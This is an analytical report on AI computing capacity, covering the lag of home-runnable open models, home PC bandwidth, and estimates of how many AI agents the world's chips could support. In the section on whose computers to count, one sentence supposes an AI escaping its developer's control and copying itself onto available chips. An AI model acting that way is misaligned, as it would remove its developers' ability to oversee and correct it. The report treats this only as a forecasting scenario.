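When size is not limited, open models trail the best closed models by less time than home models do. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. In the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that open models have caught up about twice as fast in each new phase of AI development. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1, the first widely known reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the article treats as the start of the period of capable agents.

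However, Kimi K2.6, the model that caught up with Opus 4.5, has 500 GB of weights, far too much for almost any home computer. Home users have to wait for a much smaller model that achieves similar results.

Benchmarks may also make the lag look too short. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their chosen tests, but SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to better software around Fable and partly to developers training models on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks.

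The lag also varies by subject. In computer security, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open model GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

A lag in months is the time between the best models first reaching a given level and home machines reaching that same level, which stays fixed. Suppose a datacentre model first wrote an insurance office's letters well enough in January 2025. On Epoch AI's estimate, a gaming GPU could start doing the same sometime between July 2025 and January 2026. Letters of this kind would then no longer need datacentre chips, however much the best models improved.

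The models that home machines can run stay 6 to 12 months behind the best models in datacentres. If the best models improve faster, the same lag means a larger difference in ability. Home machines can therefore ease a shortage of computing power for tasks that AI could already do a year ago, but not for tasks that have only just become possible.

### How much memory home machines have

The best-known figures on home hardware come from Valve's monthly survey of the machines people use with Steam, its shop for computer games. In spring 2026, the most common amount of system memory was 16 GB, which 41% of surveyed machines had, according to Techlomedia (2026). A smaller share must therefore have had 32 GB.

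The survey is less reliable on graphics memory. TweakTown's *Half of all PC gamers now have GPUs with more than 8GB* was based on the April 2026 results. By July, 16 GB had become the most common amount, at 25.9% of machines, just ahead of 8 GB at 25.3%, according to PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec*. But HotHardware pointed out that the most popular card sold with 16 GB, the RTX 5060 Ti, accounted for only 2.4% of machines, and some of those were the 8 GB version. It suspects that many of the 16 GB machines have no separate graphics card and are reporting system memory that the processor shares with its graphics unit. This shared memory is much slower than a graphics card's own memory. Earlier in the year, PC Gamer reported that Valve had corrected an error in how the survey recorded graphics memory.

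Gamers also buy better machines than most people, so Steam's shares are probably too high for PCs in general. The table uses lower shares, which are guesses. It also assumes that 1.5 billion PCs are in use. That is a round figure, not a count, though Microsoft says that Windows alone runs on more than a billion active devices. Each percentage point equals 15 million PCs, so readers can adjust the results for other shares.

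| Model | Memory for the weights | Home machine needed | Assumed share of PCs | Number of PCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small: Qwen3-8B, 4-bit | About 5 GB | 16 GB of memory | 50% | 750 million |
| Medium: Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, 4-bit | 19 GB | 32 GB | 10% | 150 million |
| Large: DeepSeek V4 Flash, mostly 2-bit | 81 GB | 128 GB | 0.2% | 3 million |
| Trillion-parameter: Kimi K2.6, 4-bit | 500 GB or more | 512 GB, with little or no room to spare | 0.001% | 15,000 |

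The estimates in the first two rows could be wrong by a factor of two or three, and those in the last two by a factor of ten or more. Even so, the number of suitable machines falls much faster than model size rises. Kimi K2.6 needs about 26 times as much memory as the medium model, but only one ten-thousandth as many PCs can run it.

Phones outnumber PCs but have less memory. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested an iPhone 16 Pro, which has 8 GB of memory and reads it at 60 GB per second. Running a 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B, the phone answered 38% of a sample of the questions and took 37 seconds per question. A Mac Studio took 3.5 seconds with the same model.

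### The combined bandwidth of the world's PCs

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a machine writes, so it offers one way to compare all the world's PCs with all its accelerators. An older PC with two channels of DDR4-3200 memory reads about 51 GB per second, and a newer one with DDR5 reads about 100. Together,

1.5 billion PCs × 50–100 GB per second = 75–150 million TB per second.

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million TB per second. It multiplied the number of chips shipped each quarter by each chip's rated bandwidth. The estimate ranges from 68 to 75 million because Epoch AI is uncertain which versions of the chips sold best. On these figures, the world's PCs have at least as much bandwidth as its AI chips, and perhaps twice as much. Including gaming GPUs would add another 30 million TB per second to the PC total, assuming 100 million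 cards at 300 GB per second each.

This lead cannot have lasted long, because the stock of PCs grows much more slowly than the accelerators' total. Epoch AI found that the total was growing 4.1-fold a year, fast enough to pass even 150 million TB per second in about six months. At 2.6-fold a year, the recent growth rate of 8-bit computing power, that would take ten months.

### Equal bandwidth, unequal output

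Home PCs would produce far fewer tokens than accelerators with the same total bandwidth. Most home PCs cannot hold a large model. Those that can would serve only one person at a time, so a rack with a full batch and the same bandwidth would produce about 18 times as many tokens with Kimi K2.6.

Batching also saves energy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on a Mac Studio and on a B200 accelerator. For the same energy, the B200 gave 2.3 times as many correct answers as the Mac with one question at a time, and about 28 times as many with 64 questions at once. The measurements cover only the graphics processor in each machine, so they leave out cooling and the rest of the datacentre.

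To see how the losses add up, suppose each of the 150 million PCs with 32 GB in the table runs Qwen3.6 35B-A3B and handles requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

| Assumption | Tokens per second for each PC | Total (billion tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing at the bandwidth limit | 60 | 9 |
| Writing at two-thirds of the limit, as in tests of home processors | 40 | 6 |
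| Including 48 seconds to read each input | 14 | 2.1 |
| Available eight hours a day | 5 (daily average) | 0.7 |

Slow prefill reduces the PC's output the most. Writing each answer takes only 25 seconds, so the PC would spend about two-thirds of its time on prefill.

The number of hours that home machines would be available is also a guess. A PC that its owner switches off at night contributes nothing during those hours, and a laptop running on its battery cannot do much. People also use their machines for other things, and a model that takes up 19 of 32 GB of memory would interfere with those uses.

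The PCs' 0.7 billion tokens per second is about a thirtieth of the 20 billion that Epoch AI estimated for the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is for inputs of the same length, but for a model, Kimi K2.6, that uses ten times as many weights per token. Yet the PCs have about half as much total bandwidth as those chips, with 14 million TB per second compared with about 29 million for roughly 3.6 million accelerators.

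Home machines could still answer easy questions in place of datacentres. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day's traffic of 80 million questions and sent each one either to a small model on a Mac or to Qwen3-235B on an H200 accelerator. A program that chose correctly 80% of the time cut energy use by 64% and cost by 59%, compared with sending everything to the large model. But most of the saving came from using smaller models, which datacentres could also run on accelerators. The simulated H200 also served only 16 questions at once. A datacentre with batches of several hundred would have a much lower cost per question, so sending some questions to home machines would save less.

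### DeLong's estimate

The economist DeLong (2026) argued in *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs* that most of the world's computing power "now sits in people's pockets and on their desks". DeLong guessed that the world's machines can perform 10¹⁰ TOPS in total, where one TOPS is a trillion 8-bit operations per second, and that datacentres and other heavily used computers have about 4 × 10⁸ of this, or 4%. If people could keep all the idle machines busy, the world would do about 20 times as much useful computing as it does now.

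The figure for datacentres is much too low. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. At about 2,000 TOPS each, they come to 3 × 10¹⁰ TOPS, three times DeLong's total for the whole world and 75 times the figure for datacentres. Epoch AI's later count of 20 million by the end of 2025 gives 4 × 10¹⁰ TOPS. Both counts leave out ordinary servers, because Epoch AI tracks only dedicated AI chips from the largest designers.

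DeLong could still be right about where most computing power is if home devices also have more than 10¹⁰ TOPS. If people own 7 billion phones and PCs, these would have to average about 6 TOPS each to match the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The iPhone 16 Pro's AI unit is rated at 35 TOPS, but a typical home CPU reaches only about 1, and many older and cheaper phones have no AI unit. The two totals may therefore have been close at the end of 2025. If the stock of AI chips has since grown 2.6-fold, home devices would now need to average about 15 TOPS to match it, which is much less likely.

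Whichever total is larger, idle home machines are a much smaller reserve than DeLong suggested. If they have 10¹⁰ TOPS, using every one of them at full speed would add about a quarter to the capacity of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. DeLong also calculated that 500 people with machines like his own, at 100 TOPS each, could do 1% of the world's computing work, but by his own figures it would take 50,000. With 4 × 10¹⁰ TOPS in datacentres, matching 1% of that capacity would take 4 million such people.

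DeLong called these numbers guesses and acknowledged that much of the home capacity is unavailable, because phones run on batteries and security systems keep outsiders off many computers.

### Pooling home computers

Several PCs can share a model that is too large for any one of them, with each machine holding some of the layers. Petals, which researchers launched in 2022, did this over the internet with volunteers' GPUs. Its developers reported about one token per second with BLOOM, an open 176-billion-weight model, and later up to six per second with the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. These speeds were much faster than running such models on a single gaming GPU too small to hold them, but slow for a person waiting for an answer and far too slow for most agents.

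The connections between homes cause most of the delay. Suppose a group of people with 32 GB PCs wants to run Kimi K2.6, and each can spare 24 GB of memory. They need 21 PCs, and every token has to pass through all of them in turn. If each transfer takes 50 milliseconds, the transfers take just over a second per token, while the PCs need less than 0.2 seconds to read the weights. The group could keep the PCs busier by sending many users' texts through the chain at once, but each user would still get less than one token per second.

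Long inputs are also slow because each PC has to send the next PC 7,168 numbers per token, or about 14 KB at 16 bits. For an input of 128,000 tokens, that is 1.8 GB, which takes 12 minutes to upload at 20 megabits per second. The chips in a GB200 rack exchange the same data in a fraction of a second. Volunteers can also switch off their machines at any time, and users have to trust strangers with their text.

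Pooling works much better when each machine can do its share alone. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, divides its work into separate pieces that each fit on one computer. In 2020 its volunteers supplied more than 10¹⁸ operations per second, about as many as 15,000 H100s can perform at 32-bit precision.

Some AI work can be divided in the same way. Thousands of PCs could each use a small model to translate or summarise a few documents from a large collection, and return the results hours later. DeLong's Mac Studio, which had 36 GB of memory, took five hours to scan a French book and translate it into English, though he had not yet checked whether the translation was any good.

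## Estimates of how many AI workers the chips could support

Home machines would add little to what datacentres can do with language models, so most estimates of the number of AI workers count only accelerators. Forecasters have made these estimates in three ways. Some calculate how many copies of a model could run on the machines that trained it. Others divide the tokens a company's chips can generate by the tokens a worker needs. The newest estimate starts from the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory.

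### Copies on the training cluster

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the machines used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

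Both claims depend on how much more computation it takes to train a model than to run it. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training text, while running the model takes about two per weight for each token it processes. The computation used to train a model of any size could therefore process about three times as many tokens as the training text contained. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the same computation could process about 45 trillion. At Epoch AI's rate for human thought, 240,000 tokens per working day, that is almost 190 million working days. Developers usually train larger models on more text, which raises the number further.

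Karnofsky's figure requires a very large training run. Suppose a system took 10³⁰ operations to train and needs 10¹⁴ per second to run, which is Byrnes's upper bound for the brain. Then the same arithmetic could run it for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 320 million years.

AI 2027 forecasts that the largest training run by early 2027 will use 2 × 10²⁸ operations, a fiftieth of the previous figure. Using this smaller number lowers the total to about 6 million years, which is closer to Amodei's "millions".

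Llama 3 70B shows what the method gives for a real cluster. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on clusters of about 24,000 GPUs. If one H100 generates 2,000 tokens per second with the 70-billion-weight model, and each copy writes 40 tokens per second, the cluster can run

24,000 × 2,000 ÷ 40 = 1.2 million copies.

This calculation leaves out the memory for each copy's KV cache. At 1.2 million copies, each H100 has to hold 50 copies' caches. If eight H100s share the weights at 8 bits, each chip has about 71 GB left, or 1.4 GB per copy. That is enough for about 4,300 tokens, a few pages of text.

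An agent that works with long documents needs much more memory. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 uses a 17 GB cache for 128,000 tokens. The 70-billion version has 80 layers instead of 32, so its cache is 2.5 times as large, about 42 GB. Each H100 could then hold fewer than two copies, and the whole cluster could hold about 40,000, a thirtieth of the original estimate.

The problem could be worse for a model as large as the brain. If a model had 100 trillion weights and each copy's cache took up 1% as much memory as the weights, each cache would need about 1 TB at 8 bits, and a million copies would need more than 10 million H100s. Newer designs, however, have smaller caches relative to their size. Kimi K2.6 has 14 times as many weights as Llama 3 70B, but its cache at 128,000 tokens is only about 4.5 GB.

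### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* includes the cache in its calculation from the start. It assumes that in early 2027 the leading AI company has a model equivalent to one with 10 trillion weights, all active. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 5 TB. The company runs its AI researchers on a hypothetical chip of its own, as large as 60 H100s, with 17.8 TB of memory. After the weights and 1.8 TB for other purposes, 11 TB remains for caches. The forecast allows each copy 20,000 tokens of text and arrives at 440 copies per chip, or 440,000 on 1,000 chips.

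That leaves 25 GB for each copy's cache. A plain cache with the dimensions in the forecast would need about ten times as much, even at 4 bits, so the result holds only if the model compresses its cache heavily, as many current models do.

The same 1,000 chips could instead run far fewer copies much faster. A chip running 440 copies reads 16 TB of weights and caches for each step, so each copy writes 45 tokens per second. If the company spreads each set of weights over ten chips and serves only ten copies from it, each copy writes 1,350 tokens per second, but only 1,000 copies can run. Total output falls from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million.

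The forecast uses a mixture of the two. In the first quarter of 2027, the company devotes 6% of its computing power, or about 4,000 of these chips, to AI researchers. It runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second, which the forecast estimates is about 20 times the speed of human thought. By the last quarter, it runs 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, because it has more chips and has shrunk the model to 2 trillion weights. The forecast's opening summary instead gives about 1 million copies at 50 times human speed for the end of the year.

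How much work the copies could do depends on their speed as well as their number. At 20 times human speed, the 300,000 copies could do as much thinking as 6 million people working at the same time, if their tokens are as useful as human thoughts.

The forecast's hardware figures have been close so far. It projected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and the industry had sold about 20 million by then. The assumption that the model will shrink is much more speculative. It depends on the scenario's rapid automation of AI research, in which the model becomes far more capable than any human researcher while shrinking by four-fifths.

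### Whose computers to count

*Counting AGIs* (artificial general intelligences) also assumes that the first human-level systems would run only on the computing power used to train them. It argues that a company that built such a system would be competing with other firms for chips and could not easily get more than it already had, and that a government would probably keep the system on its own machines for security. If several companies or countries succeeded at about the same time, the essay would multiply its count by two or three.

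Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that the count should include most of the world's computers, including home PCs. A company whose AI could do any remote job would earn more from each chip than anyone else, so it could outbid other cloud customers and keep spending the profits on renting more chips until it had nearly all of them. If two companies had such systems, they would bid against each other, but the chips would run human-level AI whichever company won. The same would happen if someone stole the model and published it, or if the AI escaped its developer's control and copied itself.

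One reply was that the money would take time to arrive. Customers would first have to decide to buy the AI's work, and cloud companies can't immediately drop their contracts with other customers. The developer might therefore get only a small share of the available chips in the first round of buying. The essay's side agreed that the developer would gain more computing power over time, but was unsure how fast.

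They also argued that the early period could be long, because AI progress might stall at around human level, governments might pause it, or a war over Taiwan might cut off the chip supply. Byrnes answered that these events would delay the next, more capable system but would do little to stop the existing one from spreading to existing chips. He accepted that for some months the system might run only on the developer's machines, but he thought this would matter only if the developer did something in that time that changed what came afterwards.

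The two sides are partly answering different questions. The developer's chip count is the better guide to the first few months, but estimates of how much human work AI could replace over several years should rely more on the world's total. Recent open models support Byrnes on how long the first period might last. In early 2026 they trailed the best closed models by about four months on average, and anyone with enough hardware can run them.

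The estimated number of AI workers depends heavily on which chips are counted. In autumn 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly a twentieth of the 20 million that the industry had sold by the end of that year. Adding home PCs would make little difference if the AI workers are language models, because PCs would generate far fewer tokens than accelerators. Home PCs would matter much more if Byrnes is right that human-level AI will be a different kind of system, small enough to run on a gaming GPU.

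### Tokens generated by one company

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on the tasks its models could already do. Epoch first used two methods to estimate how many tokens GPT-5 could generate in a day.

The first method estimates daily token output from the hardware. About 44% of OpenAI's 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 480,000, were running models for users, while the rest were training models or running experiments. Epoch AI assumed that these chips achieved 5% to 30% of their rated speed, which gives about 10²⁵ operations a day. It guessed that GPT-5 has 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters and therefore needs 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token. The chips could then generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

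The second method starts from use. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, and Epoch AI took the average to be 4,000 tokens long. Other companies' use of the model through OpenAI's programming interface added an estimated quarter:

4 billion × 4,000 × 1.25 = 20 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing this by the tokens a person would need gives the number of workers:

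- At the speed of human thought, 240,000 tokens per working day, the answer is about 80 million workers.
- At the rate GPT-5 needed for METR's software tasks, 800,000 to 8 million tokens per working day, it is between 2.4 million and 24 million.

The published median is 7 million AI workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. But the article's subtitle gives "tens of millions", and the text describes the result as around 500 times a brain-based count of 100,000, which would be 50 million; the median is only 70 times that count. The median is also close to the middle of the METR range alone, 7.5 million, whereas a midpoint between the METR figure and the figure for human thought would be about 25 million. The article probably kept some wording from an earlier version of the calculation. Both 7 million and 50 million are well within the confidence interval, so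 the inconsistency matters less than the uncertainty about how many tokens a day's work takes.

Much of this capacity was already in use, because the second method counts tokens that ChatGPT was sending to its users. OpenAI could not have deployed 7 million AI workers on other jobs without taking computing power away from those users. The estimate also covers only the tasks that GPT-5 could do. Seven million is more than three times the number of people employed by the world's largest employer, but only about 0.2% of the world's workforce.

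### Memory shipped through 2027

A year later, Epoch AI made an estimate for the whole world. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, started from projected shipments of HBM between 2025 and 2027, because HBM is the bottleneck in making accelerators. They calculated how many GB300 accelerators, or chips equivalent to them, that memory could supply. The last step is a multiplication:

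concurrent agents = GB300-equivalents × agents per GB300

According to the summary of the full report, the chips could run 33–171 million agents using the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the estimate covers five models. It is lowest for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 30–60 million agents, and highest for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The hardware is the same in every case, so a GB300 can run roughly 30 to 60 times as many agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro as with Fable 5.

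Developers publish the size and design of open models, but not of closed models such as Fable 5. Anyone can measure how many users a chip can serve with an open model. The full report also uses the cost of an hour of agent work, presumably to cover closed models. If so, its results depend on how much of the price is profit. If a developer charges twice what its computing power costs, an estimate based on its prices would be half the number of agents its chips could run.

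These numbers are capacities, and the actual number of agents would be lower. Building datacentres takes time, so some of the chips shipped by the end of 2027 will not be running by then. Developers also need chips for training. If they used 44% of the chips to run models, as OpenAI did in 2025, the range for the most capable models would fall to 15–75 million. In a separate check on revenue, Li and Bye assumed that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers, which would leave 7–34 million.

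### From agents to full-time workers

Li and Bye convert agents into full-time workers by weekly hours alone:

168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 full-time equivalents per agent

33 million × 4.2 = 139 million

171 million × 4.2 = 718 million

1.9 billion × 4.2 = 8 billion

The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, so even the lowest figure exceeds their total working hours. The highest figure is more than twice the world's workforce.

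The factor of 4.2 applies only to an agent that always has something to do. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) defines a digital employee as a system that can work eight hours a day, five days a week, given only a rough request, which excludes systems that spend most of their time waiting for a person's next command. The most advanced coding agents could already run for hours without help when the essay appeared in March 2026, but an agent that stops at six in the evening because nobody is there to answer its question works far fewer than 168 hours a week.

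Estimates based on token counts need a smaller correction. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day already include those produced at night, so dividing them by the tokens equivalent to a person's eight-hour day already accounts for round-the-clock operation. Multiplying the result by 4.2 would count the nights twice. Only weekends still need to be added, which means multiplying by 7 ÷ 5, or 1.4. This raises the median from 7 million workers to about 10 million full-time equivalents.

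The hours conversion also treats an hour of an agent's time as equal to an hour of a person's. At 35 tokens per second, an agent generates 126,000 tokens an hour. If it needed as many tokens as GPT-5 did for METR's software tasks, it would take between 48 minutes and nearly eight hours to do what a person does in one hour. At the slow end, an agent running nonstop would do about half as much work in a week as one full-time employee.

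Compared with the speed of human thought, about 8 tokens per second, the same agent is about four times as fast and would count as almost 18 full-time workers. One agent could therefore equal anywhere from 0.5 to 18 full-time workers, depending on the kind of work it does. Li and Bye's figure of 4.2 falls within this range.

### A check against token capacity

Token capacity provides a separate check. The starting point is Epoch AI's set of totals for Kimi K2.6 on the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. Dividing them by 35 tokens per second, the minimum speed for each user, gives the number of agents. For requests with 128,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, it is

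500 million ÷ 35 = 14 million.

With 25,000 tokens of input, total output rises to 6 billion tokens per second, enough for about 170 million agents. With 8,000 tokens of input, it rises to 20 billion tokens per second, enough for about 570 million agents.

The figure for long inputs is probably too low for agents, because it was calculated as if the chips processed all 128,000 tokens again for every 1,000 they wrote. In the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded, nearly all of the input could typically come from the cache of earlier turns. If the chips reused the whole cache, they would spend almost no time reading new input, and memory bandwidth would set the limit.

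Epoch AI's corrections for real hardware make it possible to estimate that limit. To write 35 tokens per second for every agent, a rack has 28.6 milliseconds for each step, of which 5 milliseconds go on fixed delays. At 30% of its rated bandwidth, it can read about 4.1 TB in the remaining time. The weights take up 0.5 TB of this, which leaves 3.6 TB for caches of 4.5 GB each:

3.6 TB ÷ 4.5 GB = about 790 agents per rack.

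The chips sold by the end of 2025 would fill about 48,000 racks, so they could run about 38 million agents working with long texts. Speculative decoding would raise that number.

This estimate can be compared with the one for 2027 after two adjustments. The GB200 and GB300 made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, so including the other chips multiplies the total by about 2.5. Epoch AI expects inference capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, or 11.6-fold in two years:

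38 million × 2.5 × 11.6 = 1.1 billion agents by the end of 2027.

That is a little over half of the 1.9 billion Epoch AI calculated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is close agreement for two estimates with such different starting points. The first adjustment is crude because it assumes that the other chips can run as many agents per unit of arithmetic speed as the GB200 and GB300. If the chips could run only 33–171 million agents using the most capable models, each agent would need between 6 and 33 times as much hardware as one using Kimi K2.6. That is plausible for larger models, though nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

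### Why the estimates differ

The table compares the estimates. The last column converts agents using only hours, except for the OpenAI figures, which are based on tokens and need correcting only for weekends.

| Estimate | Hardware | Agents at once | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Computing power that trained the first human-level AI | Several hundred million | More than 1 billion |
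| Llama 3 70B, short texts | 24,000 H100s | 1.2 million | 5 million |
| Llama 3 70B, 128,000 tokens | 24,000 H100s | 40,000 | 170,000 |
| AI 2027, early 2027 | 6% of the leading company's computing power | 300,000, at 20 times human speed | 1.3 million, or 25 million allowing for speed |
| Epoch AI, GPT-5 on software tasks | OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference | | 3–34 million |
| Epoch AI, GPT-5 at the speed of human thought | The same | | 110 million |
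| Epoch AI's token capacity, 128,000 tokens of input | GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 | 14 million, or 38 million if agents reuse their caches | 60–160 million |
| Epoch AI's token capacity, 8,000 tokens of input | The same | 570 million | 2.4 billion |
| Li and Bye, most capable models | Memory shipped from 2025 to 2027 | 33–171 million | 140–720 million |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

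The estimates differ partly because they count different amounts of hardware. An estimate based on OpenAI's inference chips covers only about 2% of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, while one based on the memory shipped through 2027 covers several times the world's present stock. Readers can correct for this fairly easily by scaling an estimate to the share of chips they have in mind.

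The choice of model can change the number of agents the same chips support by a factor of 30 to 60, as the figures for Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro show. It is also the assumption that changes fastest. Stewart reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the cost of a task that now needs the most capable model would fall about 50-fold in a year and a half. Forecasts that hold the model fixed therefore understate how many agents could later do today's tasks, but tasks that need the newest models will still require much more hardware.

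Text length matters almost as much. It changes the token capacity for Kimi K2.6 40-fold and the number of Llama copies 30-fold. An AI worker that answers short, separate questions needs relatively little hardware, while one that has to keep a large project in context needs far more. Much paid work is of the second kind. Reusing the cache reduces the computation, but the cache still takes up memory while the agent waits for a tool or a person.

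Epoch AI used two definitions to estimate how many GPT-5 tokens correspond to an hour of human work, and the results differ by a factor of up to 33. The estimates also cover only that one model, in 2025. A newer model may use fewer tokens for the same task, or many more because it reasons for longer.

Speed affects how many agents a chip can run more than how much work they do in total. Artificial Analysis tests how many DeepSeek V4 Pro agents a system can run at 20, 60 or 180 tokens per second each. A chip could run at most a ninth as many agents at 180 as at 20, and in practice fewer, because smaller batches waste more of its capacity. But each agent would also finish its tasks up to nine times as fast. Employers would choose fast agents for urgent jobs and slow ones for bulk work, such as processing a million invoices.

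These assumptions depend on each other. A cheap model may need more tokens than an expensive one for a difficult task, and it may fail more often, so 1.9 billion agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro would not do 11 to 58 times as much useful work as 33–171 million running the most capable models.

None of these counts is adjusted for failed work. If an agent completes half of its tasks and someone can tell at once which ones failed, it needs two attempts per task on average, and the number of useful workers halves. At a success rate of 10%, the number falls to a tenth. For a task the model never completes, it is zero, however many chips are available. In November 2026, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*, researchers tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees.

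Checking also takes people's time. If a person needs ten minutes to check each hour's worth of an agent's work, 720 million full-time equivalents would need 120 million full-time checkers, more than the number of knowledge workers in the United States.

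## Evidence from chip supply, prices and use

Both a shortage of hardware and the limited abilities of AI agents seem to restrict how much human work AI can replace. For most of 2025 and 2026, buyers wanted more AI computing power than cloud companies had available to rent. But even OpenAI's researchers, who have unusually generous access to AI, saw their agents fail at more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours.

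### How fast capacity is growing

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when sales of the H100 took off. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not yet appeared in the company's reported sales in July 2026.

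The supply of Google's TPUs is growing faster than the total. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of the chips shipped each quarter doubled over the same period to 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of all the computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

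The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. At that rate, a shortage of agents would get worse only if demand for them grew more than 4.6-fold each year.

### Memory, packaging and power

Besides HBM, an accelerator needs logic chips, which do the arithmetic, and a packaging process that joins the two. The main packaging process is CoWoS, from the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips.

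AI companies can get more logic chips by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. But they already buy nearly all HBM and CoWoS capacity, so getting more of either requires new production lines. TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity quickly, from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Epoch AI had to infer chip numbers from revenue and guess what companies held in stock, but these errors are unlikely to close the gap between 90% and 12%.

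The HBM shortage also affects home computers. HBM and ordinary PC memory are both forms of DRAM, and the same few companies make them, so a factory that switches to HBM makes less memory for PCs. Micron, one of the three largest, announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so that it could supply larger customers. Graphics cards are becoming more expensive too. Gigabyte and Asus raised cost prices for models such as the RTX 5080 from November 2026, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a machine-written news summary. Higher prices discourage people from buying PCs with 32 GB of memory or more, the ones that could do some of the work that would otherwise go to datacentres.

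Chips also need buildings and electricity before they can run. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year it said installation took weeks. But some sellers record a sale well before the chips reach a datacentre. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that if the whole delay between sale and use was six months rather than three, 12 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 instead of 16 million. That would leave a gap of 8 million between sales and use. When sales triple in a year, even a normal delay leaves a large share of the chips waiting for installation, so this gap does not prove that construction was running late.

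Power could become a tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by January 2026 would draw more than 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the datacentre. OpenAI's datacentres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier. The company expects to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, which is about as much power as all those chips together would draw.

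### Who uses the chips

At the end of 2025, the laboratories that develop the best-known AI models, including those at Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the use of fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents, or 20–30% of those in operation. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but roughly half of that goes to its cloud business. Meta owns about a tenth, and in mid-2025 it used perhaps half of that to choose posts and advertisements for its users.

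A chip that ranks Instagram posts could run an AI agent instead. When Anthropic runs short of computing power, this is partly because other companies hold the chips and find it more profitable to keep them. Anthropic can get more chips by paying more, as Steven Byrnes predicted the developer of a human-level AI would. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 datacentre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

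If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple what they have each year while the world's total triples, they will hold about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production allows. The industry's capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, so Epoch AI doubts that production could speed up much unless AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

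### Tokens supplied and tokens wanted

In May 2026, Epoch AI compared its capacity figures for Kimi K2.6 with the number of tokens people might want. The capacity figures range from 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second, depending on input length. Epoch AI put demand at 200 million to 4 billion, growing about tenfold a year, while capacity grows 3.4-fold.

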